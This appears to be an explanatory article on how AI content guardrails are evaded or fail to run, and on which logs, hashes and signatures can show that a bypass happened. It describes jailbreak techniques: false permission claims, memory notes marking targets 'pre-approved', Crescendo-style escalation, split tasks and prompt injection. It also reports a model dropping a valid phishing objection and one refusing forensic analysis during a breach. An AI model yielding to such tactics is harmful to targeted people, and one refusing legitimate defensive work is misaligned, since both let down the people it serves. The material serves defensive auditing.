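# Bypass of AI content guardrails during inference, and the records that can show whether it happened

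## What content guardrails are and what counts as a bypass

A content guardrail is a check on the input or output of an AI model that blocks, alters or flags content the service operator prohibits. Guardrails work during inference, when a trained model answers requests. Most are separate from the model, so an operator can add or remove one without changing the model's weights. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails for large language models, sorts them by whether they act before the model receives the prompt, while it computes a response, or after it has produced one. Many guardrails are classifiers, which are smaller models trained to tell prohibited text from permitted text. Others are word lists, pattern rules, or a second language model used as a judge.

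From here on, the example is an invented public chat service that handled 1,000,000 requests in one month. Version 3 of its content policy, which the service applies, requires an input classifier to assess every prompt and an output classifier to assess every answer before delivery. The operator wants to claim that no guardrail was bypassed that month. That claim covers each of the million requests, so we start by following one.

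### The path of one request

Before sending the user's message to the model, the service puts system instructions ahead of it. The operator uses these instructions to set the model's role and limits. The service may also add earlier turns, stored memory, search results or files. System instructions steer the model but return no verdict, so they are not a guardrail.

The input check comes next. Some services give it only the latest message, while others give it everything. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, classifiers run on every user request and cover everything the model reads, so a web page or file can trigger a block even when the user's own words would not. The check usually returns little information. Flowable's *Guardrails*, the documentation of a workflow product, specifies that an external checking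 service receives a text and must return "passed" as true or false. The service may also return a reason and, for inputs, a sanitized copy with placeholders for names or phone numbers.

Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* traces one blocked prompt through Cloudflare's gateway, which sits between applications and model providers. A user asks how to steal company data without detection. The gateway sends the prompt to Llama Guard 3 8B, a moderation model from Meta, which returns "safe: false" for the category of non-violent crimes. The customer had set that category to block, so the gateway returns a short error message instead of forwarding the prompt. If the customer had chosen the other available setting, flag, the gateway would have forwarded the prompt to the model despite the same verdict.

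If the prompt passes, the model may still decline, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. These trained refusals vary considerably in strength. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI supplements trained refusals with system-level classifiers and offline detection. Offline detection can find abuse, but too late to stop an answer from being delivered.

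A trained refusal is text from the model, with no separate verdict behind it, so anyone who counts guardrail interventions has to distinguish it from a classifier stop. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier stop has the stop reason "refusal", while the model's own refusal arrives as a standard text response. Anthropic's billing guide for its Fable 5 model, however, states that both have that stop reason and that a category field identifies the classifier. Counting by the category field therefore looks safer than counting by the stop reason.

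The output check receives the answer and often other text with it. The classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes a short policy text, the user's prompt and the response, and returns a verdict at each point in the response. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single one that judges the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own.

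Guardrails also differ in when they let the user see the text. On several of its endpoints, the security company F5 collects and checks the whole response before the client sees any of it. Most chat services instead stream an answer, showing it as the model produces it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to check a stream. In the default mode, the guardrail scans each chunk of text before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, the user gets chunks immediately while the scan runs in the background, so the guardrail can block only the text that comes after it detects a problem. Even when text is scanned before release, the user can receive part of a blocked answer. The data company Redpanda says that when the guardrail in its own gateway blocks a batch, the caller has already received the earlier batches, and the gateway does not recall them.

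According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the user receives a preset blocked message, the answer with sensitive details masked, or the answer unchanged. In Anthropic's consumer products, a less capable model can also answer the blocked request, with a notice telling the user about the switch.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

A classifier normally produces a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide which scores count as a flag. If $s(x)$ is the score of text $x$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the guardrail flags $x$ when $s(x) \geq \tau$. Two rates describe the result:

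$$\text{recall} = P(s(x) \geq \tau \mid x \text{ prohibited}), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = P(s(x) \geq \tau \mid x \text{ permitted})$$

Recall is the share of prohibited items that the guardrail flags, and the rest are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that it flags. Raising the threshold $\tau$ never adds texts to the flagged set, so it cannot raise either rate. It usually leads to fewer false positives but more misses. One service may have many thresholds. *PGuard* (2026) uses separate ones for queries and responses, and for text with and without images.

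Operators tend to set thresholds to limit false alarms, because blocked customers complain. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. In the example service, those rates would produce 500 and 3,800 flags in the month, respectively. Neither rate measures how many prohibited answers went unflagged.

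Setting a guardrail's threshold to limit false alarms can greatly reduce its recall. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons in words before it gives a verdict. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guardrails based on text similarity, with a threshold at which none of 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models raised an alarm. For one model, this reduced detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. On harmless tasks with new templates and formats, 15 of that model's 192 replies still raised alarms, as did 69 of the other's.

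A better classifier can reduce this trade-off. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, then rewrote the rules behind it and retrained it. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model. An auditor would be equally interested in how often the new classifier misses harmful content, but the company says only that it would "still generally trigger" for such content.

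The rates also change over time. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens to probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations, when a developer updates the model but leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged. The paper counts a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. An operator can easily mistake the fall for an improvement, because they notice only that there are fewer complaints.

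Errors are also harder to count when answers are streamed. *SentGuard* (2026) checks an answer after each sentence, evaluating everything written so far. A harmless answer counts as a false alarm if the guard flags it at any point, so a threshold that works for finished answers may block too many streamed ones. A prohibited answer counts as a miss only if the guard never flags it, so a flag at the ninth sentence counts as a detection even though the user may already have read the first eight.

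### Evasion and non-enforcement

A bypass occurs when a system delivers content that the stated policy prohibits, or delivers a response without the check that the policy requires. Both conditions depend on a policy, so the operator has to write one first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also starts with a policy. Developers turn a rule about users (they may not use the model for cyberattacks) into a requirement on the safeguards (they must prevent such use), and preferably specify which attackers they have in mind.

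Evasion is bypass in which the guardrail runs and wrongly lets the content through. Disguising the content is one of several classes of evasion. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so a classifier that received only the output had little evidence that it was harmful.

Non-enforcement is bypass in which the guardrail does not run, or runs and nobody acts on its verdict. Suppose the operator of the chat service attaches its policy to inputs only. Redpanda's gateway permits this setup, in which the guardrail does not evaluate responses. Every answer then goes out without the output check that version 3 requires. Each of those deliveries is a bypass, even if the answer is a harmless recipe, because non-enforcement, unlike evasion, does not require prohibited content.

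The formal definition in Wang and colleagues covers only evasion. They count an attack as successful when the guardrail's assessment is "allow" and a judge finds the response harmful:

$$\text{Assess}(\mathcal{G}_R, X) = \text{allow} \;\wedge\; \text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_R$ is the guardrail, $X$ the prompt or response that it inspects, $R$ the response and $G$ the harmful objective. The formula doesn't cover a guardrail that was switched off, because without an assessment there is no "allow". It also requires someone to judge the content under the policy to decide whether an evasion took place, and people will disagree about borderline answers. Whether a required check ran is a question of fact, at least if someone kept the records.

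Wang and colleagues also distinguish two rates that testers sometimes confuse. The pass guardrail rate is the share of attack attempts that the guardrail lets through, and the attack success rate is the share that end in harmful output. If an attack gets past the input classifier but the model refuses it as trained, it counts toward the first rate but not the second. Such an attack is not a bypass, provided the output check ran on the refusal, because the user received nothing prohibited.

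Asynchronous streaming is an intermediate case. The guardrail cuts off the stream when it finds prohibited text, but by then the system has already sent the start of the answer unchecked. Version 3 requires a verdict before delivery, so sending that opening unchecked counts as non-enforcement. It would not breach a policy that only required a scan of every answer, though delivering any prohibited text would still be a bypass.

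### Configured, ran, acted, caught

People who say that a guardrail "was in place" may mean that the operator configured it, that it ran on the request in question, that the service acted on its verdict, or that it caught what it should have caught. Each of these can be true without the next one being true.

Configuration is the easiest to document but proves the least. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a configuration can show what a system could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. In the paper's constructed example, a firm configures an approval step for outgoing email, but the settings file records no emails, so it can't establish whether somebody approved every email in March. Settings can also exist without being attached to a model deployment. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, customers create a filter configuration first and associate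 it with a deployment afterwards. AWS periodically updates the models that power its guardrails, with no action by the customer, so a configuration that was the same in March and April may not have applied the same check in both months.

The evidence that a guardrail ran on a particular request is an entry recorded for that request. Outsiders have trouble telling whether one ran. Klymok (2025), a customer writing on a Microsoft forum, saved a content filter and tried to trigger every category, but got normal replies each time. A customer would see the same replies whether the filter never ran or ran and missed everything. However, a missing verdict does not always indicate a fault. Flowable's checks run in order and stop at the first violation, so a blocked request should have no verdict from the later checks.

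Many products have a separate setting for whether to act on the verdict. Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists an "annotate only" mode, open to approved customers, which returns the verdict with the response and blocks nothing. Flowable has a "log warning" mode that records the violation and continues. Such modes can be useful for measurement. For example, Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% in shadow deployment, where a system judges live traffic without affecting it. But if the policy required blocking, a log of correct verdicts from a shadow deployment shows that the policy was not enforced. An exchange recorded as "flagged" may not have been refused either. In their two-stage design, a flag from the first classifier, which uses less compute, sends the exchange to a second, more accurate one, and only the second classifier's verdict can lead to a refusal. Error monitoring can't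 replace a record of the action taken, because Anthropic's interface returns a classifier refusal as a successful response, not an error.

The fourth statement is the hardest to verify. When a guardrail misses prohibited content, it records "allow", just as it does for a harmless answer. The two cases can't be distinguished from these entries, however many there are, even if all are genuine. Someone has to judge the content again by other means, or estimate from tests how much the guardrail misses.

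The chat operator's claim depends on the second and third statements for all 1,000,000 requests, and on the fourth for every answer that went out. If the output check ran on 99.99% of a million answers, 100 went out unchecked. According to Zhao, a claim that anyone can audit must name the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. In that form, the operator's claim covers version 3, the one month and both kinds of bypass, and one proven case of either kind refutes it.

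### Hashes and digital signatures

Much of the evidence for such a claim consists of records that the operator keeps and others have to trust. Two cryptographic tools can make those records easier to trust. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. In Zhao's example, a mail gateway hashes each attachment it delivers. If that hash matches the one in the approval, the delivered file is the one the person approved. A chat service can likewise store the hash of an answer so that anyone who later has the text can check that it is unchanged. A hash alone gives little protection against someone who can alter both an entry and its stored hash.

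A digital signature deals with part of that problem. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the data, usually from their hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the value matches the data. If somebody without the secret key changes the entry, the check fails. The signature only ties the entry to a key. Whoever holds the key can still sign a false entry or a new version of an old one, and a log in which every signature is valid may still lack entries that nobody wrote.

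## How prohibited content gets past a guardrail that is running

A running guardrail catches prohibited content only while certain assumptions hold. Evasions can be classified by the assumption they break: that a request looks like what it is, that its stated purpose is true, that one message shows the intent, that one session shows the whole task, that instructions come only from the user, that the checker and the model process the text the same way, or that an attacker gets only one try. This classification goes out of date more slowly than a list of techniques. The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) plans to revise its taxonomy of jailbreaks periodically as new strategies appear. The broken assumption also determines what a record must contain for an auditor to find the evasion later.

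In August 2026 Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, described prompt logs from machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had exposed the logs by accident. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in them. Most of the time the user just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos doesn't say how many logs there were overall or how often attempts succeeded, and people careless enough to expose their logs may not be typical attackers. It also uses "guardrails" for both a model's trained refusals and separate checks, so its cases of compliance don't show that a classifier ran and missed something.

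### Disguised requests

A classifier learns from examples to recognize prohibited requests. If an attacker replaces the telltale words in a request with neutral ones, its score can fall below the classifier's threshold even though the model still carries it out. Talos found that the operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran hacking campaigns unattended, wrote the instructions for their AI agents in neutral verbs to avoid refusals. Role-play can also disguise a request. *AI jailbreak*, Kumari's explainer for the newspaper Business Standard, describes users who ask a model to play a fictional character or an expert who ignores the usual restrictions.

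As with any miss, the guardrail record shows only an "allow", perhaps with a low score. Only the text can reveal the disguise, so an operator who kept only hashes of the prompts could not re-examine them. The answer often reveals more than the prompt, because an answer without the harmful detail is of little use to the attacker. Checking the output therefore helps, especially if the check also reads the prompt, as the combined classifier of Cunningham and colleagues does.

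Broader checks block more harmless requests on the same subjects. Some public evaluations now measure both how often harmful requests get through and how often harmless ones are blocked. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart, and the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) weighs refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones.

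### False statements of purpose

A classifier can't check facts outside the text it receives, such as who owns a system. One of the most common bypass methods in the Talos logs was claiming to own the target system. Users also succeeded by calling their work a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws, or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people attack systems built for practice. One Chinese-speaking user repeatedly described the work as capture-the-flag, but the targets appeared to be live services, including surveillance-camera platforms. Another user, who appeared to be a legitimate researcher, gave the model the list of hosts that a real bug bounty programme had authorized for testing.

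If a policy permits authorized security testing, the same answer can be acceptable for an authorized user but a bypass for an unauthorized one. Users usually claim permission in plain words in the prompt, so a reviewer can search for the claim. But the guardrail record can't show whether the claim was true, so the reviewer can't decide the case unless somebody separately recorded evidence of the permission.

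Models may give up a correct objection on very little evidence. One user in the logs was building a system that sent mail to old addresses to find out which mailboxes were still active. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the user's service, and called the messages "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed that the service had once had about 50 million members. The model withdrew its objection and suggested an innocent reason why the datasets had other companies' names.

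An attacker can also make the claim once and have it apply to every later session. A fraudster whom Talos believed to be Russian-speaking wrote into the model's persistent memory that all targets were "pre-approved". The service loads that memory in each session, so the user's latest message doesn't have to repeat the claim. If the service records only the latest messages, reviewers will see the request but not why the model complied.

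In some of the logs, the model requested proof of permission, such as the address of the bug bounty programme or a written scope of work. In others, repeating that the work was a bug bounty was enough to get the model's help. A more reliable defence is for the operator to verify the customer and the permission before relaxing any guardrail, but this takes staff and time, and it can leave defenders without help in an emergency. Cisco Talos reports that during a breach in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response.

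### Intent spread over several messages

Some services check each message separately, so an attacker can start with ordinary questions and move toward the prohibited subject in small steps, none of which justifies a block. Microsoft described one such technique, called Crescendo, in 2024 and, as Kumari notes, said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

Sometimes a user's intent becomes clear only after they have what they wanted. In one Talos case, a user asked for a tool to test a home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. The model asked about the target, then built a basic tool. It began to object only in later messages, which pointed to a network of nearly 2,000 Android televisions under the user's control.

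A record of such a conversation consists of several "allow" entries, perhaps with a block at the end. An operator who counts that block as a success may overlook the answers already delivered. A late block is a reason to reread the whole conversation, which reviewers can do only if the entries share a conversation identifier.

To catch the pattern in time, the guardrail has to judge the whole conversation at every turn. If all turns are equally long and the classifier rereads everything, a conversation of $n$ turns requires it to process this many turns' worth of text:

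$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

A guardrail that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes 55 turns of text over a ten-turn conversation, instead of 10 if it reads each turn once. A classifier that can reuse its earlier computation needs less. Rereading can also cause false alarms, because one sensitive question early on can lead the guardrail to flag harmless questions that follow it.

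### Tasks split across sessions

Checking whole conversations doesn't help when each conversation contains only a small part of the task. The operators of Hephaestus divided their campaigns among more than a dozen specialized agents and 15 numbered playbooks, each for one stage. Because no agent had the full objective, none of their tasks resembled a complete attack. Talos found little or no sign that any model refused, and concluded that the operators had broken into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

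It may be unclear whether a bypass took place. If the policy prohibits certain content, every fragment may comply with it. If it prohibits helping with an attack, the fragments together violate it, though no single entry in the record does. The operator of the chat service would have to settle in version 3 what the policy prohibits before anyone could test its claim against split tasks.

Finding them requires a common account identifier, or another link between sessions, and enough stored text for somebody to recognize the pattern. Operators generally do this after the answers have been delivered, so they can suspend the account but can't take the answers back. They also have to keep the conversations of many innocent customers for longer and read them. A person with several accounts can still break the link, and someone who divides the work among several providers leaves each of them with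 only a part.

### Instructions from someone other than the user

A web page, email or file that an assistant reads may contain instructions that a third party planted. This is called prompt injection. The model receives the planted text along with the user's request and may follow both. If the user's request is harmless, a guardrail that checks only that request has nothing to flag.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes rates from the testing company Gray Swan that differ enormously between models: within 15 attacks, injections succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Users can exploit the same confusion themselves. Kumari mentions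 attacks that fill the model's context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

A reviewer who has only the user's prompt and the answer will see no connection between them, because the cause of the answer is in the page or file the model read. The page may have changed since, so the record needs a copy of that content as the model read it, not just a hash.

The main defence is to run the input check on everything the model reads, as Anthropic does for Opus 5, though this blocks more harmless requests. Kumari also recommends limiting what an AI agent may do and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. These measures reduce the damage from a successful injection, but they slow the agent down and don't check content. An injection is a guardrail bypass only if the content policy prohibits the resulting output. If planted text causes an assistant to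 send a customer's file to a stranger, that is a security breach even if the policy doesn't prohibit the output.

### Text that the checker and the model read differently

A classifier is often much smaller than the model it protects, so the model may be able to interpret text that the classifier can't. Kumari lists coded language, unusual spellings and translation among the ways to exploit this. The surrounding software can also create a mismatch, for example if the service shortens or cleans up a text for the classifier but sends the original to the model.

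These evasions often leave visible traces because the text looks odd, but the traces are lost if the operator stores only the cleaned-up copy. Separate hashes of the text the classifier received and the text the model received would reveal a difference introduced by the software. The hashes would match, however, if both received the same characters and only the model interpreted them correctly.

One remedy is to convert all text to a standard form before the guardrail and the model receive it, but this can damage legitimate input such as program code, where unusual characters matter. Another is to run a classifier on the model's internal signals while it generates a response, so that no separate system has to read the text. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing such classifiers, and that they can interrupt a response or block the use of a tool. The operator needs access to the model's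 internals to use one. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found that a model update can shift the classifier's error rates, so the operator also has to test it again after every update.

The Talos logs contain no sophisticated encoding, but this is weak evidence that guardrails handle it well. The attackers in those logs succeeded by simply claiming to have permission, so they had little reason to try anything harder.

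### Repeated attempts

A low miss rate protects a service much less when the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt gets through with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a probability $p = 0.001$ of getting past the guardrail, 700 attempts give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Someone who resubmits an identical prompt to a fixed classifier will normally get the same verdict, although the model's answer can vary. An adaptive attacker, who changes the prompt after each block, should do better than this calculation suggests.

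The price of searching for a bypass varies between models, as does the strength of their safeguards. The research nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

Repeated attempts are the easiest class of bypass to recognize in a record. They appear as a run of blocks from one account, followed by an "allow" for a similar request. To see this pattern, the operator has to record blocked requests as well as delivered answers. It can then limit the number of attempts or suspend accounts after several blocks. But a customer whose harmless question triggered a false alarm will also rephrase and resubmit it, so these measures will affect them too.

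Persistent attackers may also switch to another model. A Spanish-speaking user in the Talos logs spent a long time trying to persuade one model to help find flaws in Telegram apps, then moved to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. The first provider's records of that exchange could support a true claim that nobody bypassed its guardrails, even though the attack went ahead.

### Why some bypasses are more serious than others

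A bypass can give an attacker a dangerous new capability or something anyone could find with a search engine. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from zero to three:

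| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Capabilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a highly knowledgeable person | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
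| Ease of discovery | Needs large spending, elevated access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The combined rating runs from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits the other factors, so a jailbreak that anyone can use still rates low if it provides nothing new. Tom's Hardware gives denial-of-service attacks as an example, because attackers can already buy them on the black market. By that reasoning, the tool in the Talos case would probably score low unless it worked better than those already for sale. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

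The baseline moves as models and tools improve, so a rating is valid only for the date it was given. The early draft of its own severity framework that Anthropic had published when it redeployed Fable 5 has a similar moving baseline. SecurityBrief UK summarizes the draft's example, a software flaw called Log4Shell. A model that identified the flaw before its public disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal. Today the same output would count as no gain, because ordinary scanners find the flaw.

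The Fable 5 case shows why developers want an agreed scale. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found that it could get past the model's safeguards by rephrasing a security exercise as a request to fix code. The US government responded with export restrictions, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Techzine agreed, while admitting that its knowledge was limited, because less capable models, including the openly available Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In the Forum's terms, Techzine was arguing that the capability gain was at or near zero.

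Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, writes that AI companies listen to outside testers' reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix them. A common severity scale would at least let the parties argue about one score at a time. It would not settle who assigns the scores, and a developer has an interest in low ones. The Forum itself advises against relying on version 1.0 yet, and invited comments until 21 December 2026.

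The framework rates techniques by what they make possible. Kumari reports that Microsoft would instead judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access to data. These judgments can differ, since a technique rated critical may have been used only once, without harm, and a crude one may have caused a serious theft.

Neither measure affects whether a bypass occurred, so even a prohibited answer of trivial severity refutes the chat operator's claim. The operator could make the weaker claim that no jailbreak above a certain rating succeeded, but it would have to name the framework version and baseline date. That claim would also leave out non-enforcement, because if the output check never ran, the user needed no jailbreak and there is no technique to rate.

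## How a configured guardrail fails to run or to act

A guardrail can fail to run or to act even when nobody is attacking it. A developer can cause this by adding an endpoint, shortening a timeout or changing one field in a request, and users may notice only faster answers. The failure can happen at any step, from the route by which a request arrives to the account that controls the guardrail's settings.

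### Routes with no guardrail attached

On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, a developer can apply a guardrail by naming it in the request. AWS's reference page for streamed requests, *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*, lists the guardrail's identifier and version as optional. If the developer leaves them out and nothing else in the account enforces a guardrail, the model answers as usual, with no guardrail applied.

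By contrast, Azure OpenAI applies Microsoft's default safety settings to every model except Whisper, which transcribes speech. If a customer creates a stricter filter but forgets to assign it to the model, the default filter still blocks some requests, so the stricter one can appear to be working.

A guardrail can also be set to check only part of an exchange. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the policy that connects Kong's gateway to AWS's guardrails checks only inputs unless somebody changes its "guarding_mode" setting to output or both. Another Kong setting selects which parts of the conversation go to the guardrail. AWS also lets callers choose which user input to evaluate (AWS, *Use your guardrail with inference operations to evaluate user input*).

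The symptom is a route that has requests but no verdicts. A total across all routes can hide it, because the protected routes still produce many verdicts. The operator can prevent this by sending all traffic through a gateway that applies the guardrail itself. Flowable describes such proxies, including NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which applications call as if they were the model. The gateway prevents the problem only if the applications have no keys for calling the model directly.

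### Checks that return no verdict

A guardrail that crashes, times out or has an expired key returns no verdict. The service must then either deliver the content anyway (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed). Adding checks can make these failures more frequent. Flowable advises customers to enable only a few scanners in LLM Guard, a content-scanning toolkit, because too many can cause requests to time out. If the service fails open, adding scanners may therefore increase the number of unchecked requests.

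A guardrail may fail to act because of a line in the customer's own code. On Microsoft's *content filter* forum page, a user reports that Azure's filter result is always "content_filter_error". With that result, the customer's code would deliver the answer if it withholds only flagged violations, but not if it requires the filter to mark the answer as safe.

If the chat service's output classifier is down for one hour in a 30-day month and traffic is evenly spread, about 1,389 requests are affected. If the service fails closed, those users get an error message. If it fails open, the answers go out unchecked, and each is a bypass under version 3. Few of these answers are likely to be harmful. If one answer in 10,000 is prohibited, the expected number of prohibited answers among them is about 0.14.

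On those numbers, failing open looks reasonable for a service whose worst answers would only be embarrassing, but the estimate assumes that failures affect requests at random. If a very long prompt can make the classifier time out, attackers can choose which requests go unchecked. Failing closed is better wherever a single prohibited answer could do serious damage. It also causes an outage when the classifier fails, so somebody will notice the failure.

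The price is availability. If the service needs the model and both checks, and they fail independently, its availability is the product of theirs:

$$A = A_{\text{model}} \times A_{\text{input}} \times A_{\text{output}}$$

If each is available 99.9% of the time, the service is available about 99.7% of the time, so about 3,000 of the million requests fail instead of 1,000. Retries and a second copy of the classifier would restore much of the lost availability, though retries add delay. The operator could also fall back on simple local rules when the classifier is down. Flowable's parameter constraints, which include length limits and blocklists, run without an external call. But version 3 requires a classifier, so an answer checked only by a blocklist would still count as a bypass.

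### Text delivered while the check is still running

A service that streams its answers has to choose between checking text before delivery and checking it during delivery. Suppose the model produces $v$ characters per second, the guardrail scans chunks of $b$ characters, and each scan takes $d$ seconds. If the guardrail checks before delivery, the user waits this many seconds for the first text:

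$$t = \frac{b}{v} + d$$

None of a blocked chunk gets out. If the guardrail checks during delivery, text appears immediately, but a chunk that is prohibited from its first character exposes up to this many characters before the stream stops:

$$e = b + vd$$

At 200 characters per second, with chunks of 50 characters and scans of 0.4 seconds, checking the text before delivery makes the user wait 0.65 seconds. Checking during delivery exposes up to 130 characters, or about 20 words. The first 20 words of a long set of instructions may be of little use to an attacker, but 20 words are enough to reveal a password or a home address. Operators who rely on masking to protect such details have another reason to check before delivery, because AWS doesn't support masking in its asynchronous mode.

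Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends its default mode, which checks text before display, for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for applications that can't remove text after showing it. It recommends the asynchronous filter where speed is critical. Some developers find the asynchronous filter while trying to fix a slow application. In the 2024 forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a user switched to it and reported "lightning speed". Vercel's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow To Stream* lists the same switch as a user-reported solution. Someone who follows this advice may not realize they have changed a safety control.

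An auditor also has to know where asynchronous filtering is set. On Azure, only people with permission to modify filtering policies can set it up. On Bedrock, the caller sets the mode in each request, so a guardrail can match its approved configuration exactly and still run asynchronously. An auditor can discover this only from the requests or the application's code. In the logs, it appears as a verdict timestamped after the text it covers was delivered.

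According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the default interval between checks is 50 characters, so an answer of 2,000 characters needs about 40 checks. An interval of 500 characters would reduce this to four, but users would wait longer for the first text if checking happens before delivery, or see more unchecked text if it happens during delivery.

### Detect-only mode

A guardrail in detect-only mode never blocks content. Flowable calls this mode "log warning" and recommends it for development and testing, and for monitoring borderline content in production. If a guardrail goes live still in this mode by mistake, its detections look the same on a dashboard as they would if it were blocking. Somebody can see the problem only by comparing the guardrail's verdicts with what users received.

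One edit can stop several guardrails from blocking. In Flowable, a guardrail whose failure action is "Default" takes its action from a shared setting for the whole operation. If an administrator changes the shared setting to "log warning", every such guardrail stops blocking. Their own settings stay the same, so an auditor who compares guardrails one at a time would miss the change.

Whether a blocking mode works can also depend on later steps. Flowable can respond to a violation by raising an error, which the customer's workflow catches and handles. The workflow might send the case to a human reviewer, but a badly designed one could repeat the request through an operation with no guardrail. To prevent these failures, the operator can set an end date for every detect-only period and test what the user receives, not just what the guardrail logs.

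### Unsupported languages, file types and lengths

Some guardrails return verdicts on content that they can't assess. The user who reported the Azure filter error had been looking for a fix because the service did not detect a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting. A one-entry blocklist then blocked inputs containing the term, but it did not make the classifier better at assessing Cantonese in general.

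The language may also be a fixed setting. Flowable's connector for Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds personal information, defaults to English and doesn't adjust the language for each request. Unless someone edits the connector, Dutch messages go through a check set up for English, and the guardrail may record an ordinary "passed". This counts as evasion because the check ran and missed the content, even though nobody disguised anything. If the software skips a file because it can't read the format, the failure is non-enforcement.

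Long texts can cause a guardrail to fail to run or to act. Classifiers have a maximum input length, and the surrounding software may cut off anything beyond it, leaving the end of the text unchecked. The operator can reject texts that are too long, or split them and check every part. The operator can also convert speech to text before checking it. For languages in which the operator hasn't tested the guardrail, the choice is between refusing legitimate users and translating their messages first, which adds delay and translation errors.

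### Configuration drift and deletion

Configuration drift occurs when the live settings no longer match the approved ones. Microsoft lets customers set severity thresholds for each content category, separately for prompts and for answers. Varshney, a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, wrote in December 2025 that the default filters use medium-severity thresholds on all deployments. If a customer weakened the threshold for answers but not the one for prompts, a test that used only prohibited prompts would not reveal the change.

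On Bedrock, a request can name either a numbered version of the guardrail or "DRAFT", the working copy. If requests name the draft, an edit can affect live traffic before anyone approves it. Naming a numbered version prevents this, although AWS can still update the models that version uses.

Only a large change in the number of flags can reveal drift. At 500 flags a month, the chat service gets about 17 a day, and chance alone would often move that number by four in either direction. A fall to 13 would therefore be much harder to tell from chance than a fall to two or three.

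Accounts with the necessary rights can also edit or delete the guardrail itself. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete GuardRails* provides an alert for deletions, which may come from an intruder with stolen credentials or an administrator replacing an old guardrail. The alert is off by default. Once turned on, it runs every hour and searches the period from 70 to 10 minutes earlier, so it reports a deletion 10 to 70 minutes after it happens. The chat service handles about 1,600 requests in 70 minutes. The alert searches only for deletions, so an intruder who only turned down the guardrail's filters would not trigger it.

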